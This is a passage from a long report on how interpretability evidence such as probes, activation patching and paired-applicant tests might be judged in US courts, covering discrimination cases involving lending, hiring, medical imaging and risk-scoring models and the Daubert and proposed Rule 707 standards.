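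The study is also limited to one task and one small model from 2019. As of August 2026, Mahale had planned a repeat on a second model but had not run it. Mahale also chose how to turn circuits into statements. The boundaries between the size categories matter little, since other boundaries gave rates between 70% and 77%, but leaving size out of the statement lowered the rate to 57%.

### Would a yes-or-no question be more stable?

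A court might ask only whether a network uses the distance between the eyes, and it does not need a complete description of the network to answer that. Two analysts who disagree about much else could agree on the answer, as they would in the XOR example if someone asked them both to test h2.

The closest evidence in Mahale's study is a version of the statement with only two possible answers, meant for people affected by a decision and based on which part of the input mattered. It differed in 39.5% of pairs, compared with 73.2% for the version with nine possible answers. Fewer answers leave less room for disagreement, so the rate cannot go much above 50% with two answers but can reach about 89% with nine. As a share of the maximum, the two-answer version did hardly any better, at 79% compared with 82%.

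However, those answers came from an open search for a circuit. When testing for a named quantity, the expert can measure the quantity independently and predict what each intervention should do. Chen and colleagues, for example, calculated beforehand the factor by which their radar network's output should change. An analysis that doesn't match the predictions can then be counted as a failure, whereas in an open search it would be treated as one more explanation.

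Even when the quantity is named, analysts can still differ about the layer, the permitted maps, the photographs, and how large an effect counts as "yes". The two studies of CLIP embeddings gave opposite impressions of whether the embeddings reveal identity, mainly because one set a much stricter test. To get a stable answer, analysts need a question as specific as "Does changing this layer's representation of eye distance change the signature by more than a new photograph of the same person does?" Someone could use Mahale's method to test how stable the answers are by running every defensible probe and intervention for one facial measurement.

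A positive result that holds up under controls and on new faces should outweigh many failed searches, so the question should not be settled by majority vote. If nine analysts find no use of eye distance and a tenth finds it, the tenth may have looked in the right place. The expert must still disclose the failed searches, since one success in ten attempts could also be luck.

### Plans, assumptions and audits

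Mahale preregistered the main study by publishing the analysis plan and the thresholds for success before running it, and also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome. In litigation, an expert could lodge a plan before getting access to the network, and opposing experts could agree on a shared one. Preregistration makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards, but it doesn't guarantee that the planned analysis is good. In one of Mahale's planned comparisons, for example, the statements varied considerably more than the circuits' behaviour did, but the reverse was true at five of the ten circuit sizes.

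A plan records what an expert will do, but not why the result would support the conclusion. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch doesn't activate a normally inactive route. A successful patch cannot show that this assumption holds, since the patch on the earlier copying network succeeded even though it activated such a route.

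Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Eight wholly or partly treated a good test score as if it established the causal claim, and the other two were about how such methods fail. Lin and Liu chose the papers themselves, and only one person classified them, so the counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

They also had two people classify 30 papers, and again no section on assumptions was found. But the two read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely show whether a paper has such a section. They agreed on how fully the assumptions were disclosed for only 57% of the papers, so even an audit of disclosure can depend on who carries it out.

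Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions. For each assumption, authors should also say what would count against it and how the conclusions would change if it were false. An expert in a BIPA case might list as assumptions that the patched activations stay within their normal range and that the patch changes eye distance without changing apparent sex. The other side could then test both. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such lists could become boilerplate, but this seems less of a danger when an opponent has a reason to read them closely.

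Disclosing assumptions can also help explain why two results conflict. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a network. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because their methods differed. An expert witness who knew only one of the first two papers could have testified to its conclusion in good faith.

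Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms of published work, and gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. They also want auditing systems that record which experiments, assumptions and earlier claims each conclusion depends on. If researchers later found a flaw in a patching method, a lawyer could identify the expert opinions that relied on it. They warn against treating the guidelines as proof that a study is correct, and against trusting an auditing system before researchers have tested it in practice.

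## Race and sex in models for lending, hiring and medicine

In disputes about discrimination, the regulated quantity is often missing from the model's input. A lender may never ask for an applicant's race, and a hospital may give a network only an X-ray. The model may still be able to infer race from proxies in its input.

### How a model can recover what nobody gave it

Several weak clues to an applicant's race can combine into a strong one. Suppose 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, so the odds that the applicant is Black are 2 to 3. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 6% of the city's Black residents and 1% of its white residents, which multiplies the odds by six, to 4 to 1. If the applicant's college is also six times as common among Black residents as among white residents, the odds rise to 24 to 1, a probability of 96%. This calculation assumes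 the clues are independent within each group. Real clues overlap, so the true probability would usually be lower. Auditors use the first two steps, a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, to estimate race when a lender has no record of it.

A network trained to predict defaults can learn something similar if race helps to predict the defaults in its training data. But a model can also use a neighbourhood for reasons that have nothing to do with race. Imagine two cities in which group A makes up 80% of the east side and 20% of the west side. These are the default rates:

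| | Group A, east | Group B, east | Group A, west | Group B, west | East overall | West overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City 1 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 18% | 12% |
| City 2 | 18% | 18% | 12% | 12% | 18% | 12% |

In City 1, neighbourhood predicts default only because it predicts group, while in City 2 it predicts default equally well within each group. A lender that records only neighbourhoods sees default rates of 18% and 12% in both cities and will train a model with the same weights in both. Nobody could tell from the model alone whether it uses neighbourhood as a proxy for group. An auditor would need to know the borrowers' groups and compare default rates between neighbourhoods within each group.

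Evidence from inside a model is more useful when the model combines many inputs. Suppose a network merges surname, college and neighbourhood into one internal number that correlates strongly with race but barely predicts repayment within each race. If changing that number changes loan decisions, the lender will struggle to explain the number as a measure of credit risk.

### Different treatment and unequal effects

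American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms one group disproportionately without a good enough justification. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims about employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) and about housing in 2015.

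The inside of a model matters much less to a disparate-impact claim. A plaintiff can start with results, often the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group / approval rate of the comparison group

If a lender approves 45% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the ratio of the approval rates is 0.75. The dispute is then about whether the lender has a legitimate need for the model and whether another model would meet that need with less disparity, and nobody has to show that the model encodes race.

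For credit, this route has narrowed. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test", but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in April 2026. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), states that the Act does not provide for the test, mainly because "on the basis of" does not refer to the consequences of an action. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* reports that the change took effect on 21 July 2026 and adds that courts may not agree with the Bureau.

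Courts could rule either way on whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question for credit. The CFPB counts two federal appeals courts that have found disparate-impact liability in the Act, with little analysis of its text, and two that have assumed it without deciding. On 29 October, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation that represents them. Theirs is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

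Lenders still face disparate-impact claims under other laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, and some states have their own rules. New Jersey's took effect in late 2025, and the mortgage industry has sued to stop them (Lee (2026), *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The Federal Trade Commission, like the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, has stopped bringing such claims (Berry (2026), *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). In September, fourteen state attorneys general responded to the decline in federal enforcement by promising to keep enforcing civil rights protections (Smith (2026), *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

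The official commentary to the new Regulation B still prohibits neutral criteria that function as proxies if a lender "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. This prohibition depends on the lender's intention, which no probe or intervention can measure. Interpretability may therefore help plaintiffs less than the loss of the effects test suggests, even though they must now show why a model decided as it did. An expert could show that a network learned to estimate race and used the estimate, and the lender could reply that nobody intended it to.

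Telling the lender about the finding might weaken that reply. If the lender kept using the model after learning of it, a plaintiff could argue that the lender now "applied" the proxy intentionally. That argument may not be enough, since in constitutional cases the Supreme Court has required that a decision-maker act because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. An internal email about wanting fewer Black borrowers would be far better evidence of intent than anything in the model's activations.

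Another comment in the regulation allows credit scoring systems to consider age under certain conditions, but "no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable". This plainly rules out a race column in the data. It is less clear whether an internal number that a network has learned also counts as a variable. The comment adds that scoring systems generally treat all applicants objectively and so avoid disparate treatment, which suggests that its drafters were thinking of variables that people choose.

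### Paired-applicant tests

Investigators have long tested for discrimination by sending two applications that match in everything relevant except a sign of race or sex, then comparing the replies. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 résumés with randomly assigned names to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for typically Black names. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a smaller average gap of 2.1 percentage points.

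Because researchers assign names to résumés at random, a large enough difference in callbacks must come from the names. But a name can suggest social class as well as race, so researchers have to choose names carefully. The results also apply only to the employers and period tested. When critics of the new Regulation B cited the CFPB's own paired tests of small-business lending, the agency replied that it had warned in its 2024 report against generalising from a pilot study.

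An auditor can run a paired test on a hiring model by submitting the same application thousands of times with different names. This is easier than testing human employers, who may become suspicious of repeated applications. However, the test only measures the effect of the inputs the auditor changes. If the model ignores names but infers race from colleges and clubs, swapping the names will show no difference. Changing the colleges too would make the test more sensitive, but the employer could then object that the two applicants were no longer equally qualified.

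### Race in medical images

The best-known evidence that networks can recover race comes from medicine. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) describes networks trained to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. Their performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of a group than to a randomly chosen non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. The networks' AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

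Obvious explanations such as body-mass index and disease did not account for the networks' ability to predict race from X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diseases did so with an AUC of 0.61. The networks could still predict race after the researchers had filtered the X-rays so heavily that experts could not recognise them as X-rays.

These networks had been trained to find race, so the results show that scans contain the information, not that a network trained to find disease extracts it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) took up that problem in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They combined four checks on two large public collections of X-rays:

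1. Freeze a disease network and train a new final layer to predict race from its activations. This is a probe.
2. Resample the test patients so that racial groups have similar ages and rates of disease, then compare the network's errors again.
3. Train networks to predict disease, race and sex together, and compare them with networks trained on one task.
4. Find the main directions in which the activations vary, and check whether the directions that separate sick from healthy patients also separate racial groups.

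They concluded that the first check is not enough to establish whether a network uses race. Resampling removed part of the difference in error rates between groups, so some of the apparent bias came from differences between the patients in the test set. The last two checks show more clearly how a network arranges the information, but they are still observational. None of the four checks changes the representation of race in a working disease model to see whether the diagnosis changes.

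Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) came closer to a causal test in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They trained many versions of a network, varying how strongly training pushed it to keep information about a characteristic such as age. If the gap in performance between groups grows and shrinks with the amount of information kept, the network is probably using the characteristic as a shortcut. In some cases they found that a shortcut was not responsible for the unfairness. Because each version is a new network, the method gives better evidence about a way of training networks than about one finished product.

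*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used six chest X-ray collections, along with skin and eye images, and concluded that disease models use demographic shortcuts. Correcting the shortcuts made models fairer on patients like those in the training data, but not reliably at new hospitals, where models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that technical details of how staff take and process an X-ray affect predictions of race. A network that predicts race may therefore rely partly on differences in how hospitals produce their X-rays.

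A network that responds to the settings of an X-ray machine would pose a problem for a rule based on whether software measures race. A 2024 federal health regulation required hospitals to look for decision tools with inputs or factors that measure race, sex and certain other traits. Such a network does not measure race in any ordinary sense, but its mistakes may still affect one group more if hospitals use different settings for different patients.

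### Race and sex inside language models

Employers increasingly use language models to screen applicants. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) combined paired tests of such models with interventions on their activations. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and open models from the Gemma and Mistral families. Newer models have since replaced all of these at the frontier.

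When the instructions were simple, warning the models against bias removed it. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, consistently favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models could also infer race from clues such as college affiliations, with no sign of it in their written reasoning.

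Karvonen and Marks used a simple artificial dataset to find directions in the open models' activations that corresponded to race and gender. To reduce the bias, they set the activations for each applicant to a fixed value along those directions. The remaining differences were usually below 1% and always below 2.5%, and the models' general performance changed little.

For a legal claim, the paired test and the intervention together are stronger evidence than a probe. The paired test shows that the decision depends on signs of race, and the intervention shows that this dependence passes largely through the chosen directions. The evidence does not show that the directions represent only race, because they may also represent the social class that some names suggest.

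Nguyen and Tan (2025) were less successful at finding a general representation of race. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, they tested two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on invented university and job applicants whose names suggested their race. Gemma admitted 26% more white than Black applicants, and Llama hired 60% more Asian than white applicants. Rewording the instructions in several ways did not fix the bias.

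They then used distributed alignment search, which looks for combinations of activations that have the predicted effect when swapped, to find where Gemma represented race. Averaging those combinations across races reduced its bias by 37% to 57%. But a representation found in one task had only limited effect in another, and even changing the prompt's format could affect the representation.

The two papers disagree less than they might seem to, because Karvonen and Marks used mostly larger models and removed directions along which race varied, while Nguyen and Tan searched a very small model for the particular combination that drove a decision. Still, an expert who found a race direction with one prompt could not assume that the model used it with the employer's own prompt.

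No one can assume in advance which group a model will favour. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested models that turn résumés and job descriptions into embeddings and rank applicants by similarity. The models favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and female-associated names in only 11.1%. Liability does not depend on which group is favoured, because federal employment law sets the same standard for plaintiffs from majority and minority groups, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025).

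### The Justice Department and Meta's housing advertisements

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act over how Facebook chose who would see housing advertisements. The department challenged both the options that let advertisers select audiences by protected characteristics and Facebook's own algorithms. It alleged that a tool for finding users similar to an advertiser's existing customers, called Lookalike Audience and later Special Ad Audience, used race, religion and sex. It also alleged that the ad delivery system relied partly on such characteristics to decide who in the chosen audience would see the advertisements.

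Facebook created Special Ad Audiences after an earlier settlement by removing certain demographic inputs from the older tool. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues had already tested both tools from outside in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, giving them lists of users skewed by sex, age, race or politics. Both tools returned audiences that reflected these skews, even though the newer one did not receive the characteristics. This is good evidence that the output followed the characteristics through proxies, but not that any part of the system represented race.

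In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues studied how Facebook delivers advertisements by buying ads aimed at the same audience and changing only the content. In one experiment they made the pictures almost transparent, so that people saw a blank image but software could still read the original. Facebook still showed the stereotypically male and female pictures to different audiences. Users could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, so Facebook's software must have responded to the content.

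No court examined these claims, because Meta settled on the day the department filed them. The company paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty, and gave up Special Ad Audiences. It also agreed to build a system that compares the people eligible to see a housing advertisement with those who see it, and adjusts delivery to reduce the difference. By the end of 2023, the difference had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race. An outside reviewer checked compliance.

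These targets concern only results, so Meta could meet them without finding out whether its delivery system encoded race, and the reviewer could check them without looking inside the system. This is sensible for a regulator that wants fairer delivery, because measuring who saw an advertisement is far easier than explaining why they saw it. The settlement did not prove the allegation that the algorithms "relied" on race.

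### What COMPAS computes

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It does not take race as an input. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their later records. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk.

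Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings can be true. Suppose 50% of one group and 40% of another reoffend. In each group, 60% of the people a tool labels high-risk reoffend, and the tool catches 65% of reoffenders. It will wrongly label about 43% of non-reoffenders high-risk in the first group and 29% in the second. The gap comes from the different rates of reoffending, and it would appear whether or not the tool had inferred race.

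ProPublica also made a claim that bears more directly on what COMPAS computes. It found that, after adjusting for criminal record, later crimes, age and sex, Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a higher score. Whether this shows that race affects the score in some further way depends on adjusting correctly for age. ProPublica put everyone from 25 to 45 in one group. Suppose a score depends only on age, and is 9 at age 26 and 5 at age 44. Suppose also that three quarters of the Black defendants in this group are 26 and the rest are 44, with the proportions reversed for white defendants. The average scores will be 8 for Black defendants and 6 for white defendants, so race will seem to matter even though the formula doesn't use it.

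Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) made this criticism in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. They tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS formula from the Florida data and found that the score did not seem to depend linearly on age, contrary to the company's description. After subtracting their estimate of the age effect, they found that the score did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. But criminal history can itself be a proxy for race where police arrest one group more readily than another.

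In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant objected that COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, had considered his sex. The state agreed that it had, but the parties disagreed about whether COMPAS treated being male as a reason to expect more crime or only compared men with other men. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using the scores, with warnings. Neither side had the formula, which the company keeps as a trade secret. Anyone allowed to read it could probably have settled the question quickly, without the interpretability research that a neural network would require.

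### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart's lending model has had closer scrutiny than the other systems here. The company uses applicants' education, among other information, to predict whether they will repay personal loans. In *Educational Redlining* (2020), the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported a small test in which it requested quotes for a $30,000 loan for imaginary borrowers who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University.

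This shows that the model used the college, or something derived from it, but not that it used the college as a proxy for race. Graduates of the two universities might or might not default at different rates within each racial group, and we can't tell which from the model, just as we couldn't tell which city the model in the two-city example came from.

Upstart agreed with the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund in December 2020, without going to court, to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor its lending. The firm planned to check the model's inputs for protected characteristics and close proxies, measure differences in approvals and prices, and search for alternative models with smaller disparities. It published four reports between 2021 and 2024 and found disparities in approvals for Black applicants large enough to justify the search for alternatives.

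The monitor and Upstart never agreed on whether the company should adopt an alternative model. If an alternative predicts defaults slightly less well, the measured difference in accuracy could be noise, or it could cost the lender real money. The final report, in March 2024, recorded an impasse over how to judge whether such a difference matters.

The monitor examined the model's inputs and outputs, and the outputs of rival versions, and did not need to use a probe or intervene on activations. That suited a disparate-impact inquiry, which is about results and alternatives. Under the new Regulation B, the same finding of unequal approvals would no longer support a claim by itself, and an advocate would have to return to the harder question of why the model uses education.

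### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sued the company in 2023. In 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims continue. Mobley therefore does not need to prove that Workday's models encode race or age if he can show that they reject some groups disproportionately.

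The disability allegation comes closest to a claim about what the software computes. In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss an allegation that Workday's software screens people out through "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday responded that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Both statements could be true, because a gap in employment is visible on a résumé and software can mark people down for it without inferring the reason. The Americans with Disabilities Act expressly covers hiring standards that have the effect of discriminating, so the plaintiffs may succeed without showing that any model inferred an illness.

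An expert could test the allegation with pairs of résumés that are identical except for an 18-month gap in one. If the résumé with the gap scored lower, that would show that the software used the gap. The plaintiffs would then need evidence from outside the software that such gaps are more common among people with disabilities.

The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up this group and to refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, which name three features: Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting; Spotlight, which measures how well an application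 fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two different companies built these features from different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

If that is right, a test of one feature would reveal little about the others, and a test with one employer's settings might not apply to another's. The plaintiffs need something common to the whole class, so they could look for a shared component, such as one model that produces embeddings of every résumé, and show that it responds to signs of race or age whatever the settings. This is one of the few places in the case where evidence from inside a model might be worth the effort. Getting it would require Workday's cooperation or a court order, since most interpretability methods need direct access to weights and activations, as Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026)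 note in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*.

Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age claim. They have to show that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Ordinary records of which features each employer had switched on could show this, unlike a detailed study of the models. The hearing on the proposed classes is set for March 2027 (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

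## What courts and regulators require of such evidence

In American courts, a judge decides whether a jury can hear an expert testify that a network measures faces or infers race. Federal judges apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires the party calling the expert to show that four things are more likely true than not: the testimony will help the jury, it rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case.

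The Supreme Court explained how to judge reliability in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a lawsuit over whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. It suggested that judges consider:

- whether people can test the method and have done so;
- whether the method has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether standards control how experts use it;
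- whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

Judges can weigh these factors differently from case to case. State courts may use another test. In Illinois, where many BIPA cases begin, state judges look mainly at whether the field generally accepts a new method.

*Daubert* also requires testimony to fit the question in dispute. The Court's example was the phases of the moon, which can help to show whether a night was dark but not whether somebody behaved irrationally that night. Similarly, a probe with a perfect score can show that a layer encodes race, but it is of little help if the legal question is whether the network uses race. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. Inferring use from encoding without an intervention seems to leave such a gap.

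### Probes, interventions and similarity scores under *Daubert*

Afroze argues in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* that the testing factor is hard to apply to neural networks, because a network's method is not a hypothesis that a test could refute. Claims about a network's internals are easier to test. An expert can predict the signature that patching one person's eye distance into another person's face should produce, and the prediction can fail. A probe can also fail on people who were not in its training data. A similarity score is harder to test this way, because even a low score would not refute the claim that a network measures faces.

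Peer review mostly covers the general method, but the parties will usually argue about its application to one network. Much of the large literature on activation patching describes how patching can mislead, so the opposing lawyer can use it as well as the expert. Afroze adds that researchers may have validated a different version of a system from the one that produced the evidence. A company that retrains its face network every few months could raise the same objection to a study of last year's weights.

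The error rate is the factor most likely to confuse a court. If an expert reports that a probe is 97% accurate, that figure covers only the probe's guesses about photographs. The judge needs to know how often the whole procedure leads an analyst to say that a network computes a quantity when it does not. The two error rates can be very different. The earlier probe for x1 never made a mistake, yet anyone who concluded that the network used x1 would have been wrong. Courts do not always insist on detailed error rates. Afroze cites *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), in which the Sixth Circuit accepted software for analysing mixed DNA samples and did not require separate error rates for samples of different complexity.

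Intervention evidence is weakest on standards. Researchers have not agreed on a passing score for interchange intervention accuracy, and in Mahale's study two defensible analyses of one model disagreed 73.2% of the time. Filing a plan in advance only partly makes up for the lack of agreed standards.

Whether a method is generally accepted depends on the claim it is used to support. Nearly all researchers would agree that a well-controlled linear probe shows that a layer contains some information, but few would accept the probe alone as proof that the network uses that information. Distributed alignment search is more contested because its developers and critics disagree about what a successful patch means. Neuroscientists have used similarity analysis for years, but they use it to compare systems rather than to detect a specific computation.

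A judge could reasonably admit a method for one purpose and exclude it for another. A probe with proper controls should be admissible as evidence of what a network encodes, and a similarity score as evidence of whether one network is a copy of another. Of the three methods, only an intervention on the network itself fits the question of whether the network *uses* or *implements* the quantity.

The fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for federal judges, also has a chapter on AI. That chapter, *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), lists questions that judges should be able to answer, including whether a model is being used as its designers intended and whether the jury understands its limitations and risks, such as bias. These questions concern AI systems in general, but a probe is a trained model too, so a judge could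 ask an expert which people's faces the probe was trained on and whether it works equally well on other people's.

Baker and Hobart describe the case law on AI as limited and warn that courts will still have to examine each system on its facts. There is even less guidance on interpretability. The courts in *In re Facebook* and *Zellmer* did not assess a probe or a patch, so any account of how *Daubert* applies to these methods has to rely on the general wording of the rules and on cases about other technology.

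### The stalled rule on machine evidence

Rule 702 covers experts, but a party might offer a machine's output through a witness who only operated the machine. Proposed Rule 707 was meant to cover such cases. The draft that judges sent out for comment, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, but exempted basic scientific instruments.

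Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the comment period ended in February 2026. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* by the committee's chair, Furman (2026), the committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to advance the rule, rewrote the draft, and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

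The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin goes further, writing that the rule "did not survive its public comment period" in an abstract reproduced in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. That is true of the published version, but the committee had not formally abandoned the new draft when Furman wrote.

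Even if it passed, Rule 707 would seldom affect disputes about what a network computes, because the parties normally call experts. Bellin notes that experts must already show that any AI tools they rely on are reliable. Those tools would include a language model used to label the features of a sparse autoencoder.

The note accompanying the redraft says that courts should usually exclude the output of a system that nobody can explain, because the party offering it has not shown that the method is reliable. That party can overcome this by having an expert describe the training and by showing, for instance through validation studies, that errors are rare. A measured error rate can therefore make up for a missing explanation. A detailed account of a network's circuits seems less able to make up for a missing error rate, because an expert with no record of how often such accounts are wrong has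 not shown that the account is reliable.

### Admissible, sufficient and proved

A judge who admits a patching experiment is deciding that the jury may hear about it, not that the network probably uses eye distance. Furman reports that many courts had left juries to weigh the reliability requirements, which is one reason the judiciary amended Rule 702 in 2023 to state that the party offering the evidence must show the judge that it is reliable.

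Sufficiency concerns all of one side's evidence taken together. At summary judgment, the judge decides whether a reasonable jury could find for that side. Probe results can be admissible but insufficient if the law forbids a network to use a quantity and the results show only that the network encodes it. Evidence can also be sufficient without interpretability results, for example if a company's own engineers describe their software as measuring faces.

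The burden of proof determines who loses if the jury remains unsure. In a civil case, the plaintiff must usually show that the claim is more likely true than not. Meta did not have to prove that its signatures could not identify Zellmer, and it won even though the court saw no test of them. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so an experiment strong enough to win damages might be far too weak to convict.

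### From a positive result to a probability

Suppose the other evidence in a case makes it 30% likely that a network uses eye distance. An expert applies a method that detects such a computation 90% of the time when it is there, and the result is positive. The new probability depends on the false positive rate, which is how often the method gives a positive result for networks that do not use eye distance:

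probability = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × false positive rate)

For example, if 300 of 1,000 similar networks use eye distance, the method detects this in 270 of the 300.

| False positive rate | Correct detections | False detections | Share of detections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 270 | 280 | 49% |
| 5% | 270 | 35 | 89% |

With a false positive rate of 40%, a positive result would raise the probability of the plaintiff's claim from 30% to 49%, just short of the civil standard. The rate has to be below about 38.6% for a positive result to make the claim more likely true than not. The 49% result would still be relevant, because relevance requires only that evidence make a fact more or less probable. But a judge might not consider a method with so many false positives reliable.

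The starting figure matters as much as the method. If only 10% of such networks used eye distance, a positive result at the 5% false-positive rate would mean a 67% chance that this network does, instead of 89%. Courts do not ask juries for a starting figure, so jurors would have to form an impression from evidence such as internal emails or a company's research papers. Two jurors who agree about the experiment could therefore reach different verdicts.

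The weight of a negative result depends mainly on how often the method misses a real computation. In the example, a negative result lowers the probability from 30% to about 4% if the false positive rate is 5%, and to about 7% if that rate is 40%. If the method detected only half of real computations, a negative result at the 5% rate would lower the probability only to 18%. A company whose expert found nothing should therefore have to show that the expert's method usually detects a real computation when there is one.

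Experts may want to combine several tests. At the 40% rate, two positive results would raise the probability from 30% to 68% if the tests' errors were independent, but they often won't be. A probe and a patch based on the same photographs can both mistake sex for nose width, and then the second result adds little.

### Networks with a known answer

Nobody can calculate the false positive rate for most interpretability methods, because the calculation requires networks that are known not to perform the computation. With an ordinary trained network, that is what is in dispute. Published papers are a poor substitute, since researchers are more likely to write up a computation they found than one they failed to find. Tests on random networks help, but they measure only how often the method finds something in a network that has learned nothing. They don't measure how often it falsely identifies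 a correlated quantity as the regulated one, which is a more common danger in court.

Researchers can instead build networks whose computation they know. Tracr, a tool DeepMind released in 2023, converts a written program into the weights of a transformer. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* describes how to train a network to respond as a chosen algorithm would when internal values from one input are swapped into its run on another.

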